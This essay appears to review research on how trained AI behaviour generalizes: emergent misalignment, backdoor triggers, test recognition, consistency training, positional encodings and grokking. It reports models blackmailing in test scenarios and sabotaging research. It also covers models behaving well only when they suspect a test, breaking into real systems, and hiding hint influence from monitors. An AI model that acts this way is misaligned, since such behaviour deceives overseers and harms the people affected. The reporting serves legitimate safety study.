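Behaviour can also spread much further than its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for coding help with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples didn't discuss ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. In about 20% of its answers, the model did things like praising AI rule over humans or recommending dangerous doses of medicine. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The term "emergent misalignment" refers to broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind.

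Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant appeared to be harming a user who had not asked for insecure code.

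Betley and colleagues also checked whether the insecure-code training had merely undone the model's earlier safety training. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests. That model complied, but it gave far fewer bad answers to the ordinary questions than the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests.

Training on one narrow habit can thus change a model's behaviour on topics that appear nowhere in the data, so a trained disposition need not be a set of separate rules for separate situations. Later work suggests that the broad change is easier for a network to learn than the narrow one. These results don't show that honesty would spread as easily as malice. The spread was also incomplete. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, about 6% of answers were bad, and the share was higher when a question resembled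 the training data by asking for an answer formatted like code.

A trained behaviour can extend across many topics and still depend on context. In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message began with a trigger phrase, a few characters with no moral significance. The model then gave bad answers to the eight questions about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A developer who tested the model on a thousand topics but never typed the phrase would have thought it was fine.

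Researchers have begun to measure the spread of good behaviour in a similar way. A project published online as *may research note* fine-tuned small language models on nine constraints, one at a time, and tested each model on all nine. The constraints included not telling white lies, not using stereotypes and not exploiting a user's psychological weaknesses. The tests set a constraint against another value, such as the user's autonomy. The spread is the share of the possible improvement that occurred, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is how often the original model follows a constraint and *a* is how often it does so after training on a different one. For example, if training against stereotypes raised the rate of avoiding white lies from 40% to 70%, the spread would be 0.3/0.6, or one half.

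Nine constraints give 72 such pairs. Some pairs showed more spread than others, and ranking the pairs by spread gave fairly consistent results. When the researchers repeated the experiment on different samples of the data, the rankings had a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking from a second model with similar training had a correlation of about 0.63 with the first model's.

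They could also predict some of the spread without training on the constraints. For each value, they recorded the model's internal activity when it acted in line with the value and when it acted against it, then took the average difference. The more alike these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of about 0.32. Comparing the wording of the values predicted less. So far, this work covers only how training on one value affects another in similar conversations. A model could pass the tests for every pair of values and still behave differently as an agent, which the researchers leave for later work.

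In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement carries some weight because companies that train large models have more experience of this than they publish. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. Both statements can be true, since alignment training that can generalize well may still often fail to. But the later statement suggests that Anthropic's better methods had not eliminated the problem. The team now counts the basic science of generalization among its research directions.

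### When a model recognises the test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, good behaviour in any behavioural test doesn't show whether it learned to behave well in general or only in what looks like a test. This is another case of underspecification, and writing more tests doesn't help if the model recognises those too. Length generalization tests don't have this problem, because a model gains nothing by adding numbers differently when a researcher is watching.

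Models often recognise tests, and some say so in their written reasoning. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached. Something else in its reasoning might have led it both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail.

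Anthropic obtained more direct evidence with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations but had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal features (patterns of activity that represent particular concepts) that had become stronger during alignment training. Several of them concerned fake or suspicious content, and the researchers suppressed some of these while the model ran. According to another talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing the features for fake content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more.

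Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. The artificial dilemmas in its training may have contributed to this. A model that practises on thousands of invented emergencies could learn to act well in emergencies, but it could also learn to recognise invented ones.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that test awareness can make models look worse than they are. They studied agents that met a warning, restriction or other obstacle during a long task, and compared how often the agents responded properly in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation.

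Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was really testing raised its success rate substantially, and misstating the evaluation's purpose lowered the rate. For instance, an agent that thinks it is being tested on persistence might push past a restriction it would otherwise respect. The comparison with real use depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of situations, since evaluations may contain harder cases. The experiment with stated purposes avoids this problem because it changes only what the agent is told.

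A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also cause real damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the systems were real.

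When a model recognises a test, both its good and bad behaviour become weaker evidence about its values. Whether anyone real can be hurt is morally relevant, so a model that blackmails Kyle because it has worked out that he is fictional might not blackmail a real person. A model that spares him because it suspects it is being tested might still blackmail someone outside a test.

Researchers could try to keep only the runs in which the model did not notice it was being tested. They can look for mentions of testing in its written reasoning, or use a probe, a small program trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that these methods also have to be checked, which requires data from real use, the very data the test was supposed to replace. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports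 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it.

### Measuring behaviour in real use

Developers have responded by combining several kinds of measurement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three. Static evaluations are fixed sets of test cases for risks the company already knows about. Monitoring covers what models do during training and in use, including use inside OpenAI. In adversarial auditing, auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI discusses the limits of each method. In static evaluations, for example, models may recognise that they are being tested, and the results may not hold outside the test.

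Outsiders have had few chances to check such evaluations. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which its staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce intends to share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public.

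OpenAI also simulates deployment, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes. The researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue from the beginning of each one. Because the situations come from real users, they contain fewer of the oddities that reveal that a scenario is invented. Each kind of situation also appears in the test about as often as it does in real use, and the conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

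However, the conversations come from people using an earlier model. If a new model can do things the old one couldn't, people will give it tasks that the conversations don't include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. It then let some staff use the model again.

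## Positional encodings, and training a model to ignore irrelevant context

In 2024, two research groups trained small transformers that could add numbers six times as long as any in their training data. Both groups changed the positional encoding so that digits in the same column share a position. Column addition follows the same rule in every column, and the researchers built this into the model's input. A developer could try something similar with values by training a model to behave the same way whether or not a request contains flattery, for example, or has an unusual format.

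### How position enters attention

Attention determines how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. At every position, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. To score an earlier token, it multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, which the model uses to average the tokens' contents.

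If queries and keys depended only on the tokens, every 7 in "77 + 7 =" would get the same score, and the model would have trouble telling units from tens. A learned absolute encoding solves this by giving each position its own list of numbers, called a position vector, which the model adds to the token's list before the first layer.

Learned position vectors fail on inputs longer than those seen in training. If the training sequences have at most 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 is never used, so training never adjusts it to the task. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) showed the effect on a tiny task, copying the token just before the last one. A one-layer model was perfect on its training lengths of 8 to 16 tokens. On longer sequences its accuracy fell to about 7%, where guessing gives 5%, because its attention stayed on a position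 inside the training range. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer sequence did not help, and neither did weight decay, which only shrank the unused vectors toward zero.

### Relative, missing and random positions

A relative encoding gives the model the distance between two tokens instead of their positions. The rotary encoding, now standard in large language models, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow in proportion to the token's position, by *nθ* for a query at position *n* and by *tθ* for a key at position *t*. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and the rotations change that angle by (*n* − *t*)*θ*. The same two tokens therefore get the same attention score at positions 10 and 7 as at 1,010 and 1,007, and a rule such as "look one token back" carries over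 to any length.

In the copying task, the rotary model's attention peaked on the right token at every length. Accuracy still fell to 83% at 48 tokens, because softmax spreads the weight over more tokens. If each other token gets on average a fraction *r* of the target's weight, the target's share in a sequence of *L* tokens is 1/(1 + (*L* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.01, this share is 87% at 16 tokens, 68% at 48 and 9% at 1,000.

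Addition is harder for a relative encoding, because the distance between digits with the same place value changes with the length of the numbers. In "457 + 268", the two units digits are 4 tokens apart. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, they are 11 tokens apart. A model trained only on short sums has never had to match digits at that distance.

*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested new distances separately from new lengths. The models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, and the total length of the input stayed fixed, so every position was familiar. During training, the delay was between 15 and 25 tokens. At other delays, models with rotary encodings did worst and models with no positional encoding did best. Henry and colleagues also cite evidence that rotary encodings can harm length generalization. These findings are compatible with the success of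 Singh and colleagues, because their task always needed the same distance.

These models can manage without any positional encoding because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which provides some information about order. If attention at position *t* spreads evenly over everything so far, the first token gets a weight of 1/*t*, and later layers can compute *t* from that. The estimate becomes less useful as sequences grow, because 1/100 and 1/101 are almost equal and addition requires exact columns.

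Another approach is to train the model on the positions it will see in longer inputs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), traced the failure on long inputs to positions outside the training distribution, and found that relative encodings have this problem too. They number the tokens of a short training sequence with increasing numbers drawn at random from a much larger range, so three tokens might get positions 12, 57 and 301. Over many examples, the model trains on every position in the range.

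The same kind of remedy works in models without positional encodings. Recurrent models read a text in order and compress what they have read into a fixed-size summary, called the state. According to *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025), the state drifts on long texts to values that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original budget, and started each text from the state left over from a different one. Models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens then worked on texts of 128,000. So length generalization can fail whenever something inside the network takes on values it did not have in training, and positional encodings are one example.

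None of the standard encodings is enough by itself to make a transformer generalize to longer addition problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers of three sizes with nine different encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. No combination of model size and encoding kept adding binary numbers correctly as the numbers got longer. Models did generalize on other tasks, but the encoding they needed varied by task, and none of the seven theories the paper compared could predict which one would work.

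### One position for each column

The encodings that worked best on addition were designed for it. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number instead of across the whole sequence. They wrote all numbers units first, so position 1 always holds units, position 2 tens, and so on. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same idea in a slightly different format.

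In Cho and colleagues' format, the model writes the answer to 457 + 268 from the units up, as 5270. The extra digit at the end holds any carry from the last column, and is 0 here because there is none. The lowest position number assigned to the digits of 457 and 268 is arbitrary, and in this example it is 6.

| Token | 4 | 5 | 7 | + | 2 | 6 | 8 | = | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
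| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The 7, the 8 and the answer's 5 are all units digits, and all have position 8. The tens digits share position 7 and the hundreds digits position 6. To write each digit of the answer, the model can look one position below the token it has just read or written:

- **Units:** After the equals sign, at position 9, the model needs the digits at position 8. They are 7 and 8, which make 15, so it writes 5.
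- **Tens:** The digits at position 7 are 5 and 6, which make 11. The units column produced a carry, so the total is 12 and the model writes 2.
- **Hundreds:** The digits at position 6 are 4 and 2, which make 6. With the carry from the tens, the total is 7.
- **Final carry:** No digits to add have position 5, and the hundreds produced no carry, so the model writes 0.

The model also needs to determine whether the previous column produced a carry. It can check whether the digit it wrote there is smaller than the sum of the two digits it added. In the units column, 5 is smaller than 7 + 8, so there was a carry. In the hundreds column, 7 is not smaller than 4 + 2, so there wasn't. This check always works because a column that produces a carry loses 10 from its total and gains at most 1 from the column before.

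Each new digit therefore depends on at most five others, two in the current column and three in the previous one. If *a* and *b* are the digits in the current column and *c* is the carry, the model writes the last digit of *a* + *b* + *c*. This rule doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so a model that has learned it for three columns can use it for two hundred. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes position coupling more generally as a way to renumber a sequence so that the tokens a step depends on are close together.

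Cho and colleagues proved that a model with one layer and two attention heads can add numbers in this format, even when the number of digits is exponential in the length of the vector the model keeps for each token. The attention patterns in a model they trained closely resembled those in the proof.

During training, both groups started numbering positions at a random point, so that the vectors for high positions were also trained. When Cho and colleagues used a random start with ordinary consecutive positions, the models generalized poorly to longer sums. To generalize well, the models also needed the digits in each column to share a position.

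With Abacus embeddings, models trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could still solve problems with 120 digits. The best of these models also applied the same layer repeatedly, which suits addition because the same rule applies at each digit. Models with position coupling, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, stayed above 95% accuracy on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest tested. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums.

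These models still generalize only up to a limit. McLeish and colleagues started the numbering somewhere between 1 and 100, so training on 20-digit numbers left the position vectors beyond about 120 untrained. A larger range raises the limit, but the designer has to choose the range beforehand.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to sums of many numbers. It gave every digit a second position, which identifies the number the digit belongs to, and had the model write out running totals. After training on at most 10 numbers of at most 10 digits, the median model was at least 90% accurate on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models that wrote the same running totals but used other encodings failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. A version with three positions per digit, also trained on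 at most 10 digits, could multiply 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with at least 78% accuracy.

### Luck with the random seed

Shortly before these results, Zhou, Alon and colleagues had set the record for addition in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024). Their best model, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, was more than 98% accurate at 100 digits. It wrote the answer backwards and had letters marking the columns, as in the RASP-L experiments. It also used randomized positions and a relative encoding called FIRE. FIRE's input is the distance between two tokens as a fraction of the sequence length, on a logarithmic scale, so it never exceeds 1 however long the sequence is.

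But that model was the best of ten. The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, so testing on those lengths could not distinguish them, as in the sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues. On longer sums, some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others got nothing right at 90. The researchers also combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Results varied with the order even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well in almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also jumped up and down during a single run.

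Building the columns into the encoding seems to have reduced this dependence on luck, though not eliminated it. McLeish and colleagues found their results consistent enough to report the average of three runs, and Cho and colleagues reported the median of eight. But models with six layers did slightly worse on long sums than models with one to five, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger network has more room to learn shortcuts. Even when a good encoding makes the general rule easy to learn, the network may learn something else.

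### The counterpart for values

A symmetry is a change that does not affect the right answer or the right rule. Addition has a symmetry because the rule for adding a column of digits is the same wherever the column stands. People knew this symmetry in advance, and Abacus and position coupling build it into the input, so the network does not have to learn from examples which digits belong together.

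Honesty should have symmetries too: a model's truthfulness should not depend on whether the user has praised it, whether the question is in a table, or what name a company has given its assistant. Current models are far from this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often under a random name. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested models from six families on questions they could answer correctly and added a worthless hint toward a wrong option. The models switched to that option between 4% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of hint.

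Positional encodings are a separate input that the designer controls, so a researcher can renumber the digits. Flattery is part of the same text as the rest of the request, so a developer can't adjust it separately and has to train the model to ignore it.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts to train models to ignore irrelevant context. A clean prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is and offer the options 5 and 4. The wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as the user saying they like the answer 5. Training pushes the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one, which discourages sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken view. The same method applies to jailbreaks, in which someone wraps a harmful request in a role-play or other text to get the model to comply.

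They compared two losses, the loss being the quantity that training reduces. The first belongs to bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier. The model answers the clean prompt, and its answer *y* becomes the target for the wrapped prompt. The loss is

−Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | wrapped prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each token of *y*. It is small when the model would say the same thing after the wrapped prompt as it said after the clean one. Nobody has to write a correct answer, because the model supplies the target.

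The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares what happens inside the network. Its loss is the average, over layers and positions, of

‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²,

the squared distance between the list of numbers at a position in the model under training, *h*, and the corresponding list in the original model, *h*₀, which stays fixed. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts have in common. To check that the idea could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean activity into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read wrapped prompts. This raised the share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with the ACT loss got it to 64%.

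Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and the models did no worse on ordinary questions. BCT worked much better against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On prompts that only look harmful, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, the BCT model answered 75.5% and the ACT model 88.3%. The training data help explain this. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. A model could fit those examples either by ignoring the wrapping or by refusing more often. The researchers expect mixing in harmless requests to solve the problem, but they did not test this.

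### What the 2026 experiments found

Consistency training copies the model's own behaviour from one prompt to another, so the original behaviour has to be good. To see what happens when it isn't, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two of the methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, there is no cue to remove, and the model chooses among its own answers, revises them or grades them.

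The effect depended on the kind of misbehaviour. The better methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often it got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses behaviour that varies from one sample to the next and strengthens already stable behaviour. But in further tests, training on the model's own answers without selecting for consistency explained much of the improvement.

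A model may also learn to hide the influence of a cue, such as a user's hint, instead of resisting it. The clean prompt contains no cue, so the target answer never mentions one. A model trained to reproduce that answer may learn to leave the hint out of its written reasoning, where a monitor might have noticed it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) avoids this by training only on how often the model gives the hinted answer, not on how it words its response. In two open models, this reduced bias on new kinds of hint about as much as a standard method did, and the models still mostly mentioned the hint.

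Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the most informative test so far, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods (BCT, ACT, rate matching and one that compares attention patterns) on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but the improvement carried over less well to five other kinds of cue, such as a distracting fact or a planted earlier answer.

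When the suggestion was moved from the beginning of the prompt to the end, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. BCT made Llama slightly worse than it had been before training. Only rate matching on Llama held up fairly well. The training was meant to remove dependence on context, but much of what the models learned was a rule that depended on position, close to "ignore the user's suggestion if it comes first".

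The fix was similar to the one for addition. When Gupta and colleagues placed the training cues at four different points in the prompt, BCT also worked on cues at the end, although its effect on cues at the beginning was halved on Llama.

They also tested correct suggestions. On questions a model got wrong without help, the trained models followed correct suggestions far less than before, and the drop was about as large as for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the training makes a model give suggestions less weight without teaching it when to trust them. They tried to fix this by making BCT's targets depend on whether the suggestion was right, but that mostly weakened the whole effect.

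This standard is demanding because the suggestions came with no reasons, and in training they were right about one time in five, which is no better than a guess among four options. Ignoring them was sensible, since a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. So the experiment doesn't show that these models would ignore a user who offered real evidence. It does expose a gap in the earlier evaluations, which used only wrong suggestions and so gave the same score to a model that had learned to judge advice and one that had learned to disregard it. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Tang and Khanna in which two larger reasoning models agreed less with correct users after training with a target equivalent to BCT's.

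One of the trained models, Gemma, was consistent in an even simpler way: it favored the answer D. After rate matching, it answered D to 54% of the questions when there was no cue. A model that favors D regardless of the prompt will look resistant to any suggestion of A, B or C.

The training weakened the mechanism behind the bias but did not remove it. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion through to the answer and are already present after pretraining. When they reset those heads to their activity on the clean prompt, 60% to 91% of the trained models' remaining errors disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers removed at most 12%. Position coupling, by contrast, changes the input from the start of training, so there is no previously learned behavior to suppress.

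### Deciding what is irrelevant

The order of the two numbers makes no difference in addition, and a network could have that symmetry built in. If someone used the same network for subtraction, it would give the same answer to 8 − 3 and 3 − 8, and its training error would never reach zero, so the designer would soon notice the mistake. Consistency training doesn't check the model's outputs against correct answers, so its loss can reach its minimum whether the ignored feature was irrelevant or essential. Only a separate test, like the one with harmless requests, will show that the model has lost something it needed. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

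The column symmetry also holds for every sum, whereas a feature of a request can be irrelevant in one case and decisive in another. A fictional frame should not change how a model responds to a request for working bomb instructions, because the instructions work outside the story too, but it matters a great deal when the request is for a liar's dialogue. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user had asked for the code for a security class. A developer who trained the model to ignore that stated purpose would be training it to respond to a teacher who wants a flawed example just as it responds to a customer who wants a safe program. Similarly, a user who says "I'm a nurse" may be lying to get dangerous information, or may be a nurse who should get a frank answer about overdoses.

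So no fixed list of features to ignore would work for values, even if everyone agreed on what honesty requires. For some pairs of prompts, a developer can train for invariance with little risk. For example, hardly anyone thinks a model should lie more readily under a different name. It is harder to decide whether to train for invariance when the added text carries some information.

When context is sometimes relevant, training can reward correct responses instead of rewarding the model for responding the same way with and without that context. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train models on prompts containing suggestions that were correct half the time. They rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right, and the models still did well when it was. This method requires known answers, which multiple-choice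 questions have. For the nurse's question, somebody first has to decide what a good answer would be and how much her profession should change it.

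## Weight decay and grokking, and why broad traits can be cheaper to learn

Unlike position coupling and consistency training, weight decay doesn't require a designer to decide in advance what a model should ignore. It penalizes large weights in the same way on every task, and in some small networks it helps a general algorithm replace memorized answers. If one broad disposition also needed smaller weights than many narrow rules, the same penalty might help a trained value hold in new situations.

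### How the penalty works

With weight decay, training minimizes

*L*(*w*) + *λ*‖*w*‖².

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L*(*w*) is the loss on the training data, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The square root of that sum, ‖*w*‖, is the weight norm, which measures how large the weights are overall.

The penalty's gradient for each weight is 2*λ* times that weight, so at every training step the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same percentage. A weight that does nothing to reduce the loss shrinks toward zero. A useful weight settles at the value where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel out.

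Among solutions that make the same predictions, the penalty therefore favours the one with the smallest weights. Reusing parts is one way to keep the total small. A component that helps with a hundred inputs adds one set of weights to the total, while a separate component for each input would add a hundred sets. This is the main reason to expect weight decay to favour general algorithms, although a complicated algorithm could still add more to the total than a short list of memorized answers.

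### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 90 + 10 is 3. Each number was a separate token with no visible digits, so the models had to work out how the numbers were related from the entries they were shown.

In their best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the other half for about 100,000 steps. Then it began to improve, and after almost a million steps it was nearly perfect on the other half too.

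The delay depended on the amount of training data. With large training sets, accuracy on the seen and unseen parts of a table rose more or less together. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on 25% to 30% of the table, which was close to the minimum they needed, removing another 1% made the typical delay 40% to 50% longer. On some operations, networks never generalized in the time allowed. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, they only memorized, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

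Power and colleagues also tried several changes to training, such as adding noise or using a different learning rate. Weight decay helped most, and networks trained with it needed less than half as many examples to generalize as with most of the alternatives. But it was not essential. The researchers switched it off for the famous run to show how late generalization can begin.

### The algorithm behind the jump

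Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what a one-layer transformer learns when it groks addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its method adds numbers by adding angles, like the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models:

1. The model places each number on several circles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and the model represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle.
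2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine them using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. The model adds up these scores over five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

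One frequency would not be enough in practice. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from the model's output. It fell by 70% when they kept only the parts of the output that the algorithm uses, because the rest had only been adding noise.

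They could then follow the algorithm through training with two measures. The first was the loss when the model's output contained only the five frequencies, which shows how good the algorithm is by itself. The second was the loss on the training data without those frequencies, which shows how much the model still relies on memory. Training fell into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

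- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The model learns the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The algorithm gets steadily better and the model depends on it more and more. Its loss on the training pairs and on unseen pairs barely changes, but the weights shrink.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink much faster as weight decay removes the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

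So the algorithm was in place well before the jump, but the test results showed no progress for 8,000 epochs. The two measures revealed that progress, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only because they already knew the algorithm. Nobody has a comparable description of what a general value looks like inside a network, so a developer couldn't detect one forming in the same way.

### Why memorizing gets more expensive

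Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay drives the change from memorized answers to the algorithm because the algorithm needs smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory that makes predictions.

A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the right answer's logit, which makes it more confident. But higher logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If two circuits in a network both get the training data right, training can reduce the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit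 and weakening the other.

In this account, a network groks if a general circuit exists, is more efficient than memorization, and takes longer to learn. A simple simulation with one general circuit and one memorizing circuit matched this account. When the general circuit was less efficient, the network never generalized. When the network learned both circuits at the same speed, it generalized without a delay.

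Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store something for almost every new example, so its squared weight norm keeps growing. A general circuit already gives the right answer for the new example and doesn't have to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing one example adds 0.2 units of squared weight norm, and that a general circuit needs 300 units for the same level of confidence.

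| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 300 |

The critical dataset size in this example is 1,500 pairs. Weight decay favours the general circuit when the dataset is larger than this and memorizing when it is smaller. Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies the penalty on each solution by ten, so the critical size stays the same. With 500 pairs, stronger weight decay would only increase the pressure to memorize.

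Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to check how the norm each kind of network needs changes with the amount of training data. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed a larger norm as the data grew. Networks that used the trigonometric algorithm needed about the same norm for any amount of data. The norm also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some of the general ones.

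The theory also predicted an effect that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. They called it ungrokking. If a network learns the general algorithm from a large dataset and then continues training on only a small part of it, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution. The network should then lose its ability to handle unseen pairs, even though nothing in the remaining data contradicts the algorithm. Networks first trained on the full table did lose almost all of their accuracy on unseen pairs when the remaining subset was small, but kept nearly perfect accuracy when it was large enough, with a sharp boundary between the two. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as the theory had predicted.

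Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six clearly showed it. In one example, accuracy on unseen pairs rose late and settled at 83%. The theory allowed for this result but did not require it, so it supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

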